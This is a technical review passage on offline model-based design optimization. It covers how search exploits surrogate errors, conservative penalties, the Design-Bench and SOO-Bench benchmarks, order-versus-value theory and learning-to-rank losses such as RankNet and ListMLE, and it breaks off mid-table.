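# Ranking losses and gradient matching for surrogate objectives in design optimization

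## Surrogate objectives in offline design and how search exploits their errors

Offline model-based optimization searches for better designs using only a fixed record of past measurements. A design is anything that a list of numbers or symbols can describe, such as a short DNA sequence, the recipe for a superconducting material, or the proportions of a robot's legs. Every design $x$ has a score $f(x)$, for instance how strongly the sequence binds to a protein or how fast the robot runs. The function $f$ has no known formula, and measuring one of its values may take months of laboratory work. But researchers often have a dataset of earlier trials, $\mathcal{D} = \{(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_N, y_N)\}$, which pairs designs with their measured scores. The task is to propose designs that score higher than any in $\mathcal{D}$.

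Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) explain in *Design-Bench* how offline search can find a design that scores higher than any in the dataset. Suppose the score is a sum of contributions from separate parts of the design. The dataset may contain the best choice for each part without containing any design that combines them all, and a model that captures this structure can lead the search to that combination.

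The usual method has two stages. In the first, researchers train a surrogate, a model $\hat f_\theta$ (typically a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$) that predicts the score of a design. Training looks for the parameters that minimize the mean squared error (MSE) on the dataset:

$$\text{MSE}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat f_\theta(x_i) - y_i\right)^2$$

In the second stage an optimizer searches the surrogate in place of $f$. The simplest choice is gradient ascent, which starts from a good design $x_0$ in the dataset and repeats the update

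$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x \hat f_\theta(x_t), \qquad t = 0, 1, \ldots, T-1.$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \hat f_\theta$ points in the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest, and the step size $\eta$ controls how far each update moves the design. The design after $T$ steps, $x_T$, is the proposal. DNA sequences are discrete, so researchers first convert the letters into continuous numbers. Evolutionary algorithms and Bayesian optimization can also search the same surrogate. Other methods train a generative model to produce high-scoring designs directly. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews these generative methods alongside the surrogate-based ones.

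### A false peak outside the data

A surrogate can fit its data perfectly and still lead the search astray. Take a design that is a single number $x$, with the true score $f(x) = 8x - x^2$. The best design is $x = 4$, with a score of 16. The dataset holds four measurements, at $x = 0, 1, 2$ and $3$, and the best of them scores 15. Now consider the surrogate

$$\hat f(x) = 8x - x^2 + \frac{x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(9-x)}{60}.$$

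The added fraction is zero at all four measured designs, so the MSE is zero. Between them its absolute value stays below 0.15, so new test measurements between 0 and 3 would also show an excellent fit, but the two curves diverge beyond 3.

| Design $x$ | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 15 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Surrogate's prediction | 15 | 18 | 23 | 30 | 35 | 28 |

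Gradient ascent from $x = 3$ with a step size of 0.05 first moves the design to 3.13. After seven steps it reaches about 4.01, almost exactly the true optimum. But the surrogate still slopes upward there, more steeply than at the start, so the search continues. By the twelfth step the true score is lower than that of the starting design. The search settles near $x = 7.1$, where the surrogate predicts 35 and the true score is about 6.4.

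If the sign of the added fraction is flipped, the surrogate fits the data just as well but underestimates designs a little beyond 3. Gradient ascent then stops near $x = 3.3$, at a true score of about 15.5, which is still a small gain but misses better designs. Because a search moves away from designs that the surrogate underestimates and toward those it overestimates, the designs it returns are disproportionately overrated.

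Choosing the option with the highest estimated value favors overestimates even without a gradient, and even when the estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their illustration, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero and the estimates have independent, unbiased errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. With a hundred such options, it would average about 2.5. A search over designs compares many more candidates than that, and there is no reason to expect the surrogate's errors to average out to zero far from the data.

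Surrogates may overestimate designs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike those in the dataset, and optimizers can exploit these errors (Yao, Gee and Bastani, *Diversity By Design*, 2025). The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* calls this "objective hacking" or "reward hacking". It can leave the search with much worse designs than it started with. When Trabucco and colleagues ran 200 steps of plain gradient ascent on a robot-design task, starting from the 128 best designs in the dataset, the best result scored 0.293 on average, compared with 0.565 for the best starting design. Keeping the search very close to the data would avoid this, but the best designs usually lie at the edge of the dataset or outside it, so the search would miss them.

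### Conservative penalties

An influential remedy came from Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, who kept the squared error and added a penalty on high predictions away from the data. During training, their method repeatedly takes designs from the dataset and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate, which turns up designs whose predicted scores are likely to be too high. With $\mu$ standing for the distribution of these designs, the training loss is

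$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(\hat f_\theta(x) - y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat f_\theta(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat f_\theta(x)\big]\Big).$$

The term in large brackets lowers predictions on the designs in $\mu$ and raises them on the dataset, so that the surrogate does not sink everywhere, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. The final search also takes 50 steps, which keeps it roughly inside the region where the penalty has acted. The paper proves that, for a large enough $\alpha$, the designs the search reaches have an average prediction no higher than their average true score. The proof assumes that the true function and the surrogate both change at a limited rate, and that training follows the neural tangent kernel, a simplified theory of how networks train. If $\alpha$ is too small, the penalty gives no protection,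 and if it is too large, the search cannot leave the dataset. Conservative training deliberately gives up some accuracy in the predicted values for safety, and it did so before anyone proposed to stop training for that accuracy.

### Design-Bench

Most of the evidence about these methods comes from Design-Bench, which originally had eight tasks. Five remain in common use. The table gives the size of each training set and the score of its best design, on a scale where 1 is the score of the best design in a larger dataset withheld from the methods.

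| Task | Design | Score to maximize | Training designs | Best training score | Source of the "true" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 60 numbers for the limbs of a four-legged robot | Running speed | 10,004 | 0.565 | Physics simulator |
| D'Kitty | 56 numbers for the limbs of another four-legged robot | Success in walking to a fixed place | 10,004 | 0.884 | Physics simulator |
| Superconductor | 86 numbers for the amounts of chemical elements | Temperature below which the material superconducts | 17,010 | 0.400 | Learned model |
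| TF-Bind-8 | 8 DNA letters | Binding to a protein that regulates genes | 32,898 | 0.439 | Table of measurements |
| TF-Bind-10 | 10 DNA letters | The same | 50,000 | 0.467 | Table of measurements |

The benchmark leaves high-scoring designs out of the training set so that there are better designs to find. For TF-Bind-8 the training set is the lower-scoring half of all sequences, and for Superconductor it is the lower 80 percent of the known materials. For the two robots, Trabucco and colleagues write that they removed the top 40 percent of 25,009 designs. But *Guided Trajectory Generation with Diffusion Models for Offline Model-based Optimization* (2024) lists training sets of 10,004 designs each, which is 40 percent of that total, so it seems that only the bottom 40 percent was kept.

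Each method proposes 128 designs without consulting the true scores, not even to tune its settings. The benchmark then scores all 128 and rescales each raw score $y$ as

$$y_{\text{normalized}} = \frac{y - y_{\min}}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}},$$

where $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$ are the worst and best scores in the full hidden dataset. A result above 1 therefore means a design better than any in that dataset. Papers usually report the best of the 128 (the "100th percentile") and sometimes the median, averaged over several runs; the original paper used eight. The best-of-128 figure is forgiving. A method can send 127 proposals to a false peak and still do well on it, provided that one lands somewhere good. On TF-Bind-8, for example, plain gradient ascent had a best score of 0.977 and a median of only 0.609. For a laboratory that can afford to test 128 candidates the first number may be the relevant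 one, but the median says more about how often the search goes wrong.

In the Superconductor task, a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, supplies the "true" score because nobody can synthesize every proposed material. It was trained on the full hidden dataset, which is more data than any competing surrogate gets, but it is still a surrogate, and a search may score well by exploiting its errors. A random forest of this kind also cannot predict a value higher than the highest in its training data, so a material that beat every known one would get no credit for the improvement. Trabucco and colleagues accept some loss of realism to keep the benchmark practical, and report a rank correlation of about 0.92 between the model's predictions and held-out measurements. *ExPT* (2023) plotted the model's predictions against the scores in the dataset, found only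 a weak correlation, and dropped the task. These two findings are hard to reconcile, and results on Superconductor deserve less weight than results on tasks with simulators or complete tables.

Other tasks have fallen out of use altogether:

- **Hopper**, which asks for the 5,126 weights of a neural network that controls a simulated robot, has scores in its dataset that disagree with the scores its own evaluator gives. *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2023) leaves it out for that reason. *ROMO* (2023) traces the fault to an evaluator meant for normalized inputs that someone had applied to unnormalized ones. Its authors relabeled the data, though most of the designs still sat at the low end of the scale.
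- **ChEMBL**, a drug-discovery task, gives nearly the same result for every method and so cannot tell them apart.
- **NAS**, a search over neural network architectures, is expensive, because scoring a single design means training a network for 20 epochs.

Despite all this, Design-Bench is still the standard. As late as September 2026, Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on its five surviving tasks.

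### What newer benchmarks measure

A different group, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), created the best-known alternative to Design-Bench, *SOO-Bench*. They point out that Design-Bench no longer has active maintainers and fixes in advance how much of the good data a method gets to see. SOO-Bench lets the user choose what share of the best and worst designs to remove. Its tasks include the two DNA problems, several constrained engineering problems and a set of spacecraft trajectories. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes one trajectory task as choosing 22 settings for a flight to Comet 67P to minimize the total change in velocity.

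The larger difference is that SOO-Bench measures the true score of the proposed design throughout the search. In the one-dimensional example above, gradient ascent would have succeeded if stopped after seven steps, but it had failed by step twelve. In practice nobody knows when to stop, because the true scores are unavailable until the search is over. SOO-Bench's optimality indicator divides the average true score over all steps by the best score in the dataset. Its stability indicator divides the same average by the best score the search reached at any step. A combined indicator is the harmonic mean of the two. For positive scores, higher is better on all three. In the SOO-Bench experiments, some otherwise stable methods got worse between steps 100 and 150, which the paper attributes to the search entering regions unlike the data.

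Stability alone is easy to achieve, though. A method that returned the best design in the dataset at every step would score exactly 1 on each indicator, and an older generative method in the comparison did this on four spacecraft tasks. Only the optimality indicator shows whether the search has found anything new.

### Training for order or slope

Conservative methods add a penalty to the squared error. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, argue that squared error is the wrong training objective. An optimizer needs to identify which designs are better than others, and this doesn't require accurate scores. A surrogate that overrated every design by exactly 100 points would have a very large squared error but would still guide the search correctly. More generally, any surrogate that puts all designs in their true order has its maximum at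 the true best design. Tan and colleagues therefore propose training with a ranking loss, which penalizes the surrogate for putting designs in the wrong order. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, require only that the surrogate rank near-optimal designs above clearly worse ones.

A related proposal, gradient matching, trains the surrogate so that its slopes match those implied by the data, even if its values are inaccurate. It does this because gradient ascent uses only the surrogate's slope to update a design.

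Both proposals still learn from the same fixed dataset, so the problem in the one-dimensional example could arise with them too. The surrogate in that example puts the four measured designs in the right order, and its average slope between each neighboring pair is exactly right. It would therefore do as well on a ranking loss or a gradient-matching loss on those data as it does on squared error. If the new losses make search safer, it must be because training with them tends to produce a different surrogate from the many that fit the data.

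## How much of the true objective a surrogate must get right

The case for training on order rests on a short theorem in the paper by Tan and colleagues. A function $h$ is strictly increasing if $h(a) < h(b)$ whenever $a < b$. Suppose that the surrogate equals such a function of the true score at every design in the design space $\mathcal{X}$:

$$\hat f_\theta(x) = h(f(x)) \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X}.$$

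Then the designs that maximize $\hat f_\theta$ are exactly the designs that maximize $f$.

To prove it, take a design $x^*$ that maximizes $f$. For every other design $x$, $f(x^*) \ge f(x)$, and applying $h$ to both sides keeps the inequality, so $x^*$ also maximizes the surrogate. Now take a design $x'$ that does not maximize $f$. Some design $x$ has a higher true score, so $h(f(x)) > h(f(x'))$, and $x'$ does not maximize the surrogate either. Tan and colleagues prove this second half with the inverse of $h$, and they call $h$ bijective. That is not quite right, because the arctangent, for example, is strictly increasing but never reaches the value 2. Their proof still works, because $h$ always has an inverse on the values it takes.

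The condition means that the surrogate and $f$ rank every pair of designs the same way, including ties. A surrogate that differed from $f$ only by breaking ties would still be safe to search, because all its maximizers would also maximize $f$, though it might miss some of $f$'s maximizers.

### Where the argument needs "everywhere"

Written out in full, the argument for ranking goes like this:

1. The goal is to find good designs, so predicted scores matter only through the designs that the search returns.
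2. If a surrogate puts all possible designs in their true order, its best design is the true best design.
3. A ranking loss trains a surrogate to put designs in their true order.
4. An optimizer can find the surrogate's best design, or something close to it.
5. So a surrogate trained with a ranking loss leads the search to better designs than one trained with squared error.

The theorem covers all possible designs, whereas a ranking loss acts only on those in the dataset. TF-Bind-8, the smallest benchmark task, has about 65,000 possible sequences, and the training set holds the lower-scoring half. A perfect ranking of the training set therefore gives the correct order for only about a quarter of all pairs, and for none of the pairs within the higher-scoring half, where the search is supposed to end up. The robot tasks have a continuum of designs, so the share of pairs covered is practically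 zero.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a ranking loss to squared error. A surrogate with exactly the right value everywhere satisfies it too, with $h(y) = y$. The theorem shows only that getting the order right is enough, and that this is less demanding than getting every value right. The case against squared error depends on how imperfect surrogates behave. If two designs have true scores of 15 and 16, a surrogate that predicts 15.6 and 15.4 has a mean squared error of only 0.36 but ranks the worse design higher, while the surrogate that overrates everything by 100 points ranks them correctly. Near the top of the range, where scores lie close together, small errors can reverse the order.

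Finally, gradient ascent usually finds a nearby peak rather than the highest one, and would even if it could search $f$ directly, so a surrogate that orders all designs correctly does not fix this.

### Five levels of correctness

Complete order is one of several things a surrogate might get right. The table lists five and gives an example of each, using the true score from earlier, $f(x) = 8x - x^2$, which peaks at $x = 4$.

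| What the surrogate gets right | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values | $\hat f = f$ | $8x - x^2$ |
| Values up to a constant | $\hat f = f + c$ | $8x - x^2 + 100$ |
| Complete order | $\hat f = h(f)$, with $h$ strictly increasing | $e^{8x - x^2}$ |
| Gradient directions | $\nabla \hat f(x) = c(x)\,\nabla f(x)$, with $c(x) > 0$ | $8x - x^2$ up to the peak, then $16 - 3(x-4)^2$ |
| The best design alone | $\hat f$ and $f$ have the same maximizers | 1 at $x = 4$, and 0 everywhere else |

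If the design space is connected, so that a continuous path joins any two designs, matching the true objective's values up to an additive constant is equivalent to matching its gradients exactly. When the gradients of $\hat f$ and $f$ agree everywhere, their difference has zero gradient and cannot change along any path. If the space falls into separate pieces, the constant may differ between pieces, and a surrogate with perfect gradients could rank a poor family of designs above a good one.

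Order fixes the direction of the gradient but not its length. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla\big(h(f(x))\big) = h'(f(x))\,\nabla f(x),$$

and the slope of a strictly increasing function is never negative. Wherever $h'$ is positive, the surrogate's gradient points the same way as the true one. A strictly increasing function can have isolated flat spots, as $y^3$ does at $y = 0$. At designs with that score the surrogate's gradient vanishes, and gradient ascent would stall there even though $f$ still slopes upward.

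The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose that $f$ has a peak of height 10 on the left and a peak of height 6 on the right, with a valley of height 2 between them. Suppose also that a surrogate matches $f$ to the left of the valley but has three times its slope everywhere to the right. The surrogate's right-hand peak then has height $2 + 3 \times (6 - 2) = 14$. Its gradient points in the same direction as that of $f$ at every design, but it ranks the right-hand peak highest when the left-hand peak is the true optimum.

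A contour map shows when gradient directions determine the order of designs. The gradient is always perpendicular to the contour line, so if two functions share their gradient directions, each is constant along the other's contOur lines. On a map of a single round hill, each contour is one closed loop, so the two functions have the same ties and increase in the same direction from loop to loop, which gives them the same order. With two hills, a contour above the height of the pass consists of two separate loops, and correct directions do not determine whether the loops lie at the same height. In one dimension, even a single peak has this problem, because the designs at a given height are two isolated points. This is why the fourth example in the table has the right directions and the right peak, but wrongly scores $x = 3$ above $x = 4.9$.

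Whether a surrogate must rank peaks correctly depends on how researchers use it. On Design-Bench, gradient ascent usually runs separately from each of 128 starting designs, so the search doesn't require comparing peaks. If the steps are small and the surrogate's gradients point in the right directions, each run reaches the same peak it would reach on $f$. A laboratory that can build only one of the 128 final designs also needs the surrogate to rank the peaks correctly.

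Complete order implies both correct directions (except at flat spots) and the correct best design, but neither of those implies the other. The example in the bottom row gets the best design right but is useless for gradient ascent because it is flat everywhere else.

### An enormous error with the right maximizer

A surrogate can have a very large squared error and still have the right maximizer, as $e^{f(x)}$ does. At the four measured designs $x = 0, 1, 2$ and $3$, the true scores are 0, 7, 12 and 15, and the surrogate predicts about 1, 1,097, 163,000 and 3.3 million. Its mean squared error is about 2.7 trillion, but by the theorem its only maximizer is $x = 4$, the same as that of $f$.

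Gradient ascent would still fail on the surrogate $e^{f}$. At $x = 3$ the true slope is 2, and the surrogate's slope is $2e^{15}$, about 6.5 million. With the step size of 0.05 used earlier, the first update moves the design to roughly $x = 327{,}000$, where the surrogate and its gradient both round to zero on any computer, so the search stops there. Dividing each gradient by its length before each step fixes this, and the search then follows the same path on $e^{f}$ as on $f$. An optimizer that uses only the order of designs doesn't have this problem.

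### Two wrong pairs in a million

A trained surrogate will never order all designs correctly, and even a nearly correct order can put the worst design first. For example, a surrogate could rank a million designs, none of them tied, perfectly except for putting the worst one first. A search for its maximum would then return the worst design, even though the surrogate misorders only the 999,999 pairs that include that design, out of $1{,}000{,}000 \times 999{,}999 / 2$. That is 2 pairs in a million, for a pairwise accuracy of 99.9998 percent.

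A surrogate that ranks the best of a million designs first and all the others in exactly reverse order gets only 2 pairs in a million right, but the search still succeeds. Finding the maximum depends on whether the surrogate ranks the best design above the other 999,999, and an average over all pairs gives those comparisons almost no weight.

Proposing 128 designs instead of one would make the search succeed in the first case, since the other 127 would be the true top 127. But a surrogate's errors tend to cluster, because similar designs get similar predictions. If the surrogate puts the 128 worst designs on top and ranks everything else correctly, every proposal fails, and pairwise accuracy is still 99.97 percent. Tan and colleagues measure ranking quality with the area under the precision-coverage curve (AUPCC), which is the share of the surrogate's top $k$ designs that belong to the true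 top $k$, averaged over all $k$. The surrogate with the 128 worst designs on top would have an AUPCC of about 0.999.

Squared error has the same weakness. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a surrogate that is exact on 999,999 designs and predicts just over 1 for the worst has a mean squared error of about one in a million, and it fails just as badly. The trouble is in the averaging. If instead the surrogate's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth at every design, then the design $\hat x$ that it rates highest satisfies

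$$f(\hat x) \;\ge\; \hat f(\hat x) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat f(x^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; f(x^*) - 2\varepsilon,$$

so the search loses at most $2\varepsilon$. This is something that accurate values provide and order alone does not. A bound on the worst error in value limits the loss in score, whereas a count of wrong pairs does not, since a single wrong pair may involve two nearly equal designs or the best and the worst. Lyu and colleagues' requirement, that near-optimal designs rank above clearly worse ones, restores some of this by bringing the size of the gap back in.

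### Order under noise

Engineers who simulate factories, queues and communication networks argued for estimating order rather than value decades before the work on offline design. Glynn and Juneja (2015), in *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits*, credit Ho, Sreenivas and Vakili with observing in 1992 that simulations give the order of several averages sooner than their values. The approach became known as ordinal optimization. The textbook chapter *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals* gives the example that almost anyone holding a box in each hand can tell which is heavier, but few can say by how much.

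The mathematics is simple for two designs with normally distributed noise. Let the true scores differ by $\Delta$, let each simulation have noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and run each design $n$ times. The error in each average shrinks like $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The probability that the worse design has the higher average is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) \le e^{-n\Delta^2/(4\sigma^2)},$$

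where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the gap is half the noise, 10 runs per design give the wrong order about 13 percent of the time, and 100 runs about 0.02 percent of the time. The same tenfold effort makes each average only about three times as accurate. The textbook chapter gives the general reason. For the order to come out wrong, at least one of the two averages must stray from its true value by half the gap or more, and the probability of a deviation of any fixed size falls exponentially with the number of runs.

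That result assumes light-tailed noise, in which extreme values are very rare. Even then, Glynn and Juneja find that the exponential rate depends on the noise distributions, which the experimenter doesn't know. If scores have no upper limit, then without further information no procedure can guarantee a chosen error rate with a finite expected number of runs, because a design that has looked poor so far could still have a high true average due to rare, enormous scores. The guarantee is possible again if bounds on the distributions' moments are known.

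Some of this carries over to a learned surrogate when the measurements themselves are noisy. But a surrogate's error at a design is not noise in this sense, because it is the same every time the surrogate is run.

The textbook chapter applies ordinal optimization to crude deterministic models, on the grounds that a complicated error can be treated as random. In its spreadsheet demonstration, 200 designs have true scores from 1 to 200, where lower is better, and each score receives an independent random error between 0 and 100. The 12 designs that then look best include, on average, about five of the true top 12, compared with fewer than one in a blind draw. The chapter notes that this result depends on the errors being independent. Offline search violates this condition because the surrogate makes similar errors on similar designs, and the optimizer moves toward designs that the surrogate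 overrates instead of drawing candidates at random.

The same difficulty affects the chapter's advice to settle for "good enough" designs. If each of the top $g$ designs were missed independently, the chance of missing all of them would be roughly the chance of missing one, raised to the $g$-th power. A batch of 128 proposals would then be very likely to include a good design, but this independence fails when all 128 have climbed the same false peak in the surrogate.

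### Optimizers that use only rankings

Evolutionary search is a closer precedent. CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary algorithm for continuous designs, draws a small population from a normal distribution, sorts it by score, moves the distribution's center toward the better half, and adapts the distribution's shape and size. For a design with 60 numbers, such as the Ant robot, the default population is 16. The algorithm uses the scores only for sorting, so as *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016) explains, it behaves identically on $f$ and on any strictly increasing transformation of $f$, such as $e^{f}$. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) points out that a proof of convergence for one function therefore extends to all such transformations of it.

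An optimizer that uses only rankings needs only rankings from its surrogate. Loshchilov and colleagues trace this idea to Thomas Runarsson, who in 2004 judged a surrogate by whether it preserved the order of a population. Runarsson (2006), in *Ordinal Regression in Evolutionary Computation*, then trained the surrogate itself on ranks. Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010), in *Comparison-Based Optimizers Need Comparison-Based Surrogates*, use a ranking support vector machine. Given $N$ designs sorted by true score, it fits the simplest function that puts each design in the right order relative to the next, which takes $N - 1$ constraints instead of one for each of the $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. The penalty for breaking a constraint grows quadratically toward the top of the ranking, so the method gives most weight to the comparisons that decide the maximum.

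Loshchilov and colleagues tested the invariance by running their method on a standard test function and on its fourth root. The results were almost identical once they adjusted the stopping rule to match. On most of their test functions, the method needed fewer true evaluations than earlier CMA-ES surrogate methods that predicted function values. It did badly on the Rastrigin function, which has many local peaks, because it converged too early on one of them.

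Tan and colleagues believe they are the first to show that squared error is unsuitable for offline design. The broader point, that an optimizer may need the surrogate's ranking and not its values, was about twenty years old when they wrote. They applied it to offline design, where the surrogate replaces the true function during optimization. Among the earlier authors, Loshchilov and colleagues had considered such a replacement and called it "a risky option", because nothing limits the surrogate's errors outside the training sample. In their method, the surrogate screens 500 candidates per generation, and the true function then evaluates a few of them, always including the one the surrogate ranks first. If the surrogate wrongly ranks a design first, that evaluation reveals the mistake within one generation.

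A successor described in *Black-box optimization benchmarking of IPOP-saACM-ES and BIPOP-saACM-ES on the BBOB-2012 noiseless testbed* (2012) relies more heavily on the surrogate. It runs CMA-ES on the surrogate alone for several generations and then on the true function for one. The share of comparisons between the newly evaluated designs that the surrogate gets wrong determines how many generations it may run on the surrogate next time. In offline design, the optimizer can run on the surrogate for any number of generations, and the surrogate is never checked against the true function.

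### Optimization from comparisons alone

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, study an optimizer that never sees a score and can only ask which of any two designs is better. The answers may be wrong, more often when the two designs are nearly equal. For smooth, bowl-shaped functions, they prove that the optimizer converges at the same rate with comparisons as with noisy scores. If the noise is normally distributed, the remaining error after $T$ queries shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ in both cases. However, the error bound for their comparison algorithm grows faster with the number of dimensions than their lower bound for scores. With noisy measurements of the gradient, the error would shrink faster, like $1/T$.

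Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, drop the score from the problem altogether. They draw three functions of the distance from a central point: a smooth cone, a logarithm that flattens out, and a hybrid with a sudden jump. All three rank designs by distance, so any method that uses only comparisons follows the same path on each. Comparisons can still reveal the direction perpendicular to the contour through a design, which for a smooth function is the direction of the gradient. Scheinberg and Xiong show that in $d$ dimensions, finding this direction to accuracy $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $d\log(d/\epsilon)$ comparisons, and that no method can do much better. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) builds a complete optimizer from such directions, without using the gradient's length.

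Direct-search methods that only compare scores have much weaker guarantees than those that use the values, though. In their review of older methods, Scheinberg and Xiong note that the Nelder–Mead method, which sorts the corners of a moving simplex, can converge to points that are not even local optima. Direct-search methods with good guarantees accept a step only if it improves the score by a sufficient amount, and checking that requires values.

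Noisy comparisons, surprisingly, can contain more information than perfect ones. Suppose that the chance of preferring the better of two designs rises smoothly with the gap in their scores, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of choice. Write $\Psi$ for the function that turns the gap into a probability. For a small step $t$ in direction $u$,

$$P(x + tu \text{ beats } x) = \Psi\big(f(x+tu) - f(x)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \Psi'(0)\, t\, \nabla f(x)\cdot u.$$

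How often the step wins therefore determines the slope, up to the factor $\Psi'(0)$, which is the same at every design. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026) proves that such comparisons yield a fixed positive multiple of the gradient. On a connected space, this determines the values up to a scale and a constant, which is more information than their order gives. The number of comparisons needed for an error of size $\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions grows like $d^2/\varepsilon^4$, or $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ for smoother functions, and the paper proves that no estimator based on comparisons can improve on these rates.

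In all of this work, the comparisons are true, or at least right more often than not, and the optimizer can request them wherever the search has just arrived. An offline dataset also provides a comparison for every pair of its designs, but none of them involves a design that the search has newly reached. In the one-dimensional example, where gradient ascent overshot the optimum after its seventh step, a single true comparison between the seventh and eighth designs would have shown that the score had begun to fall. The surrogate ranked the eighth design higher, and the dataset, which ended at $x = 3$, contained no comparison that could correct it.

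## Ranking losses and what they keep of the measured values

Tan and colleagues took their ranking losses from research on search engines, where a training list holds the documents returned for one query. Human raters have graded each document, for instance from "poor match" to "excellent match". The grades have an order but no unit, so a model that sorts the documents correctly has captured everything in them. Measured scores in offline design, such as a superconductor's critical temperature in kelvins, also carry information in the differences between them. Some ranking losses use these differences and others ignore them.

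Ranking losses are usually classified by how many items enter the loss at once, not by what they keep of the measured values. *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval* (Liu, 2009) also follows this classification. A pointwise loss evaluates the prediction for each design separately, so squared error counts as one. A pairwise loss takes two designs and penalizes the surrogate for ranking the worse one higher. A listwise loss takes the predictions for a whole list together.

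### Four formulas

Take a list of $m$ designs with measured scores $y_1, \ldots, y_m$, and write $s_i = \hat f_\theta(x_i)$ for the surrogate's predictions.

Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced the pairwise loss RankNet and tested it on data from a commercial search engine. RankNet converts the gap between two predictions into a probability that design $i$ is better than design $j$, and compares it with a target probability. If the target is 1 whenever $i$ has the higher measured score, the loss is

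$$\ell_{\text{RankNet}} = \sum_{i,j:\; y_i > y_j} \log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right).$$

The argument for RankNet was close to the one Tan and colleagues later made. Users see only the order of the results, so Burges and colleagues argued that a method which also learns the boundaries between grades has "to solve an unnecessarily hard problem".

RankCosine treats the scores and the predictions as two vectors and measures the angle between them:

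$$\ell_{\text{RankCosine}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i y_i s_i}{\lVert y \rVert \, \lVert s \rVert}.$$

Tan and colleagues call this a pairwise loss. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2008), who introduced it, called it a "query-level" loss and contrasted it with losses on single documents or pairs. Later papers on ranking theory classify it as listwise. That fits the formula better, because the two lengths in the denominator depend on every design in the list and the loss doesn't split into a sum over pairs.

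ListNet, from Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, is listwise. It turns the measured scores into one probability distribution and the predictions into another,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{ListNet}} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that design $i$ comes first. A fuller version of ListNet compares the probabilities of all $m!$ orderings, which is infeasible for long lists, so in practice researchers use this "top-one" form.

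ListMLE is also listwise. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, imagine drawing the designs one at a time without replacement, each with a probability proportional to $e^{s_i}$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of drawing them in the true order. With the designs numbered from best to worst,

$$\ell_{\text{ListMLE}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{k=i}^{m} e^{s_k}}.$$

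The measured scores themselves do not appear in this formula. They only determine the numbering.

### Six sets of predictions for one list

Suppose three designs, A, B and C, have measured scores of 3, 1 and 0. The table gives the losses for six surrogates, four of which rank the designs correctly.

| Predictions for A, B, C | Order | Squared error | RankNet | ListMLE | RankCosine | ListNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
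| 3, 1, 0 (exact) | right | 0 | 0.489 | 0.483 | 0 | 0.524 |
| 103, 101, 100 (plus 100) | right | 10,000 | 0.489 | 0.483 | 0.261 | 0.524 |
| 30, 10, 0 (times 10) | right | 270 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0 | 3.544 |
| 27, 1, 0 (cubed) | right | 192 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.040 | 4.103 |
| 3, 0, 1 | B and C swapped | 0.667 | 1.489 | 1.483 | 0.100 | 0.596 |
| 0, 1, 3 | reversed | 6 | 6.489 | 5.297 | 0.900 | 2.930 |

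As its critics say, squared error can favor predictions in the wrong order. It is far lower for the reversed order than for three of the four sets of predictions in the correct order. But ListNet also gives the reversed order a lower loss than the predictions that are ten times too large, which rank everything correctly. RankCosine gives the swapped order a lower loss than the predictions that are 100 too high, even though that kind of surrogate served earlier as the standard illustration of why values don't matter.

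In 2008, Xia and colleagues showed that both RankCosine and ListNet can heavily penalize a correct ranking when the gaps between its scores differ from the target's, sometimes more than they penalize an incorrect ranking.

RankNet and ListMLE give all four correct rankings in this table a lower loss than either wrong one. Both losses ignore the size of the gaps between the measured scores, but they still depend on the size of the predicted gaps, so a correct ranking won't always have a lower loss than a wrong one. If the exact predictions shrank by a factor of 1,000, the order would stay correct, but the RankNet loss would rise to 2.08, above its value for the swapped order.

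### What each loss leaves free

We can compare the losses more cleanly by assuming the surrogate can produce any predictions on the training list, then finding the predictions that minimize each loss.

| Loss | Predictions at the minimum | What they preserve |
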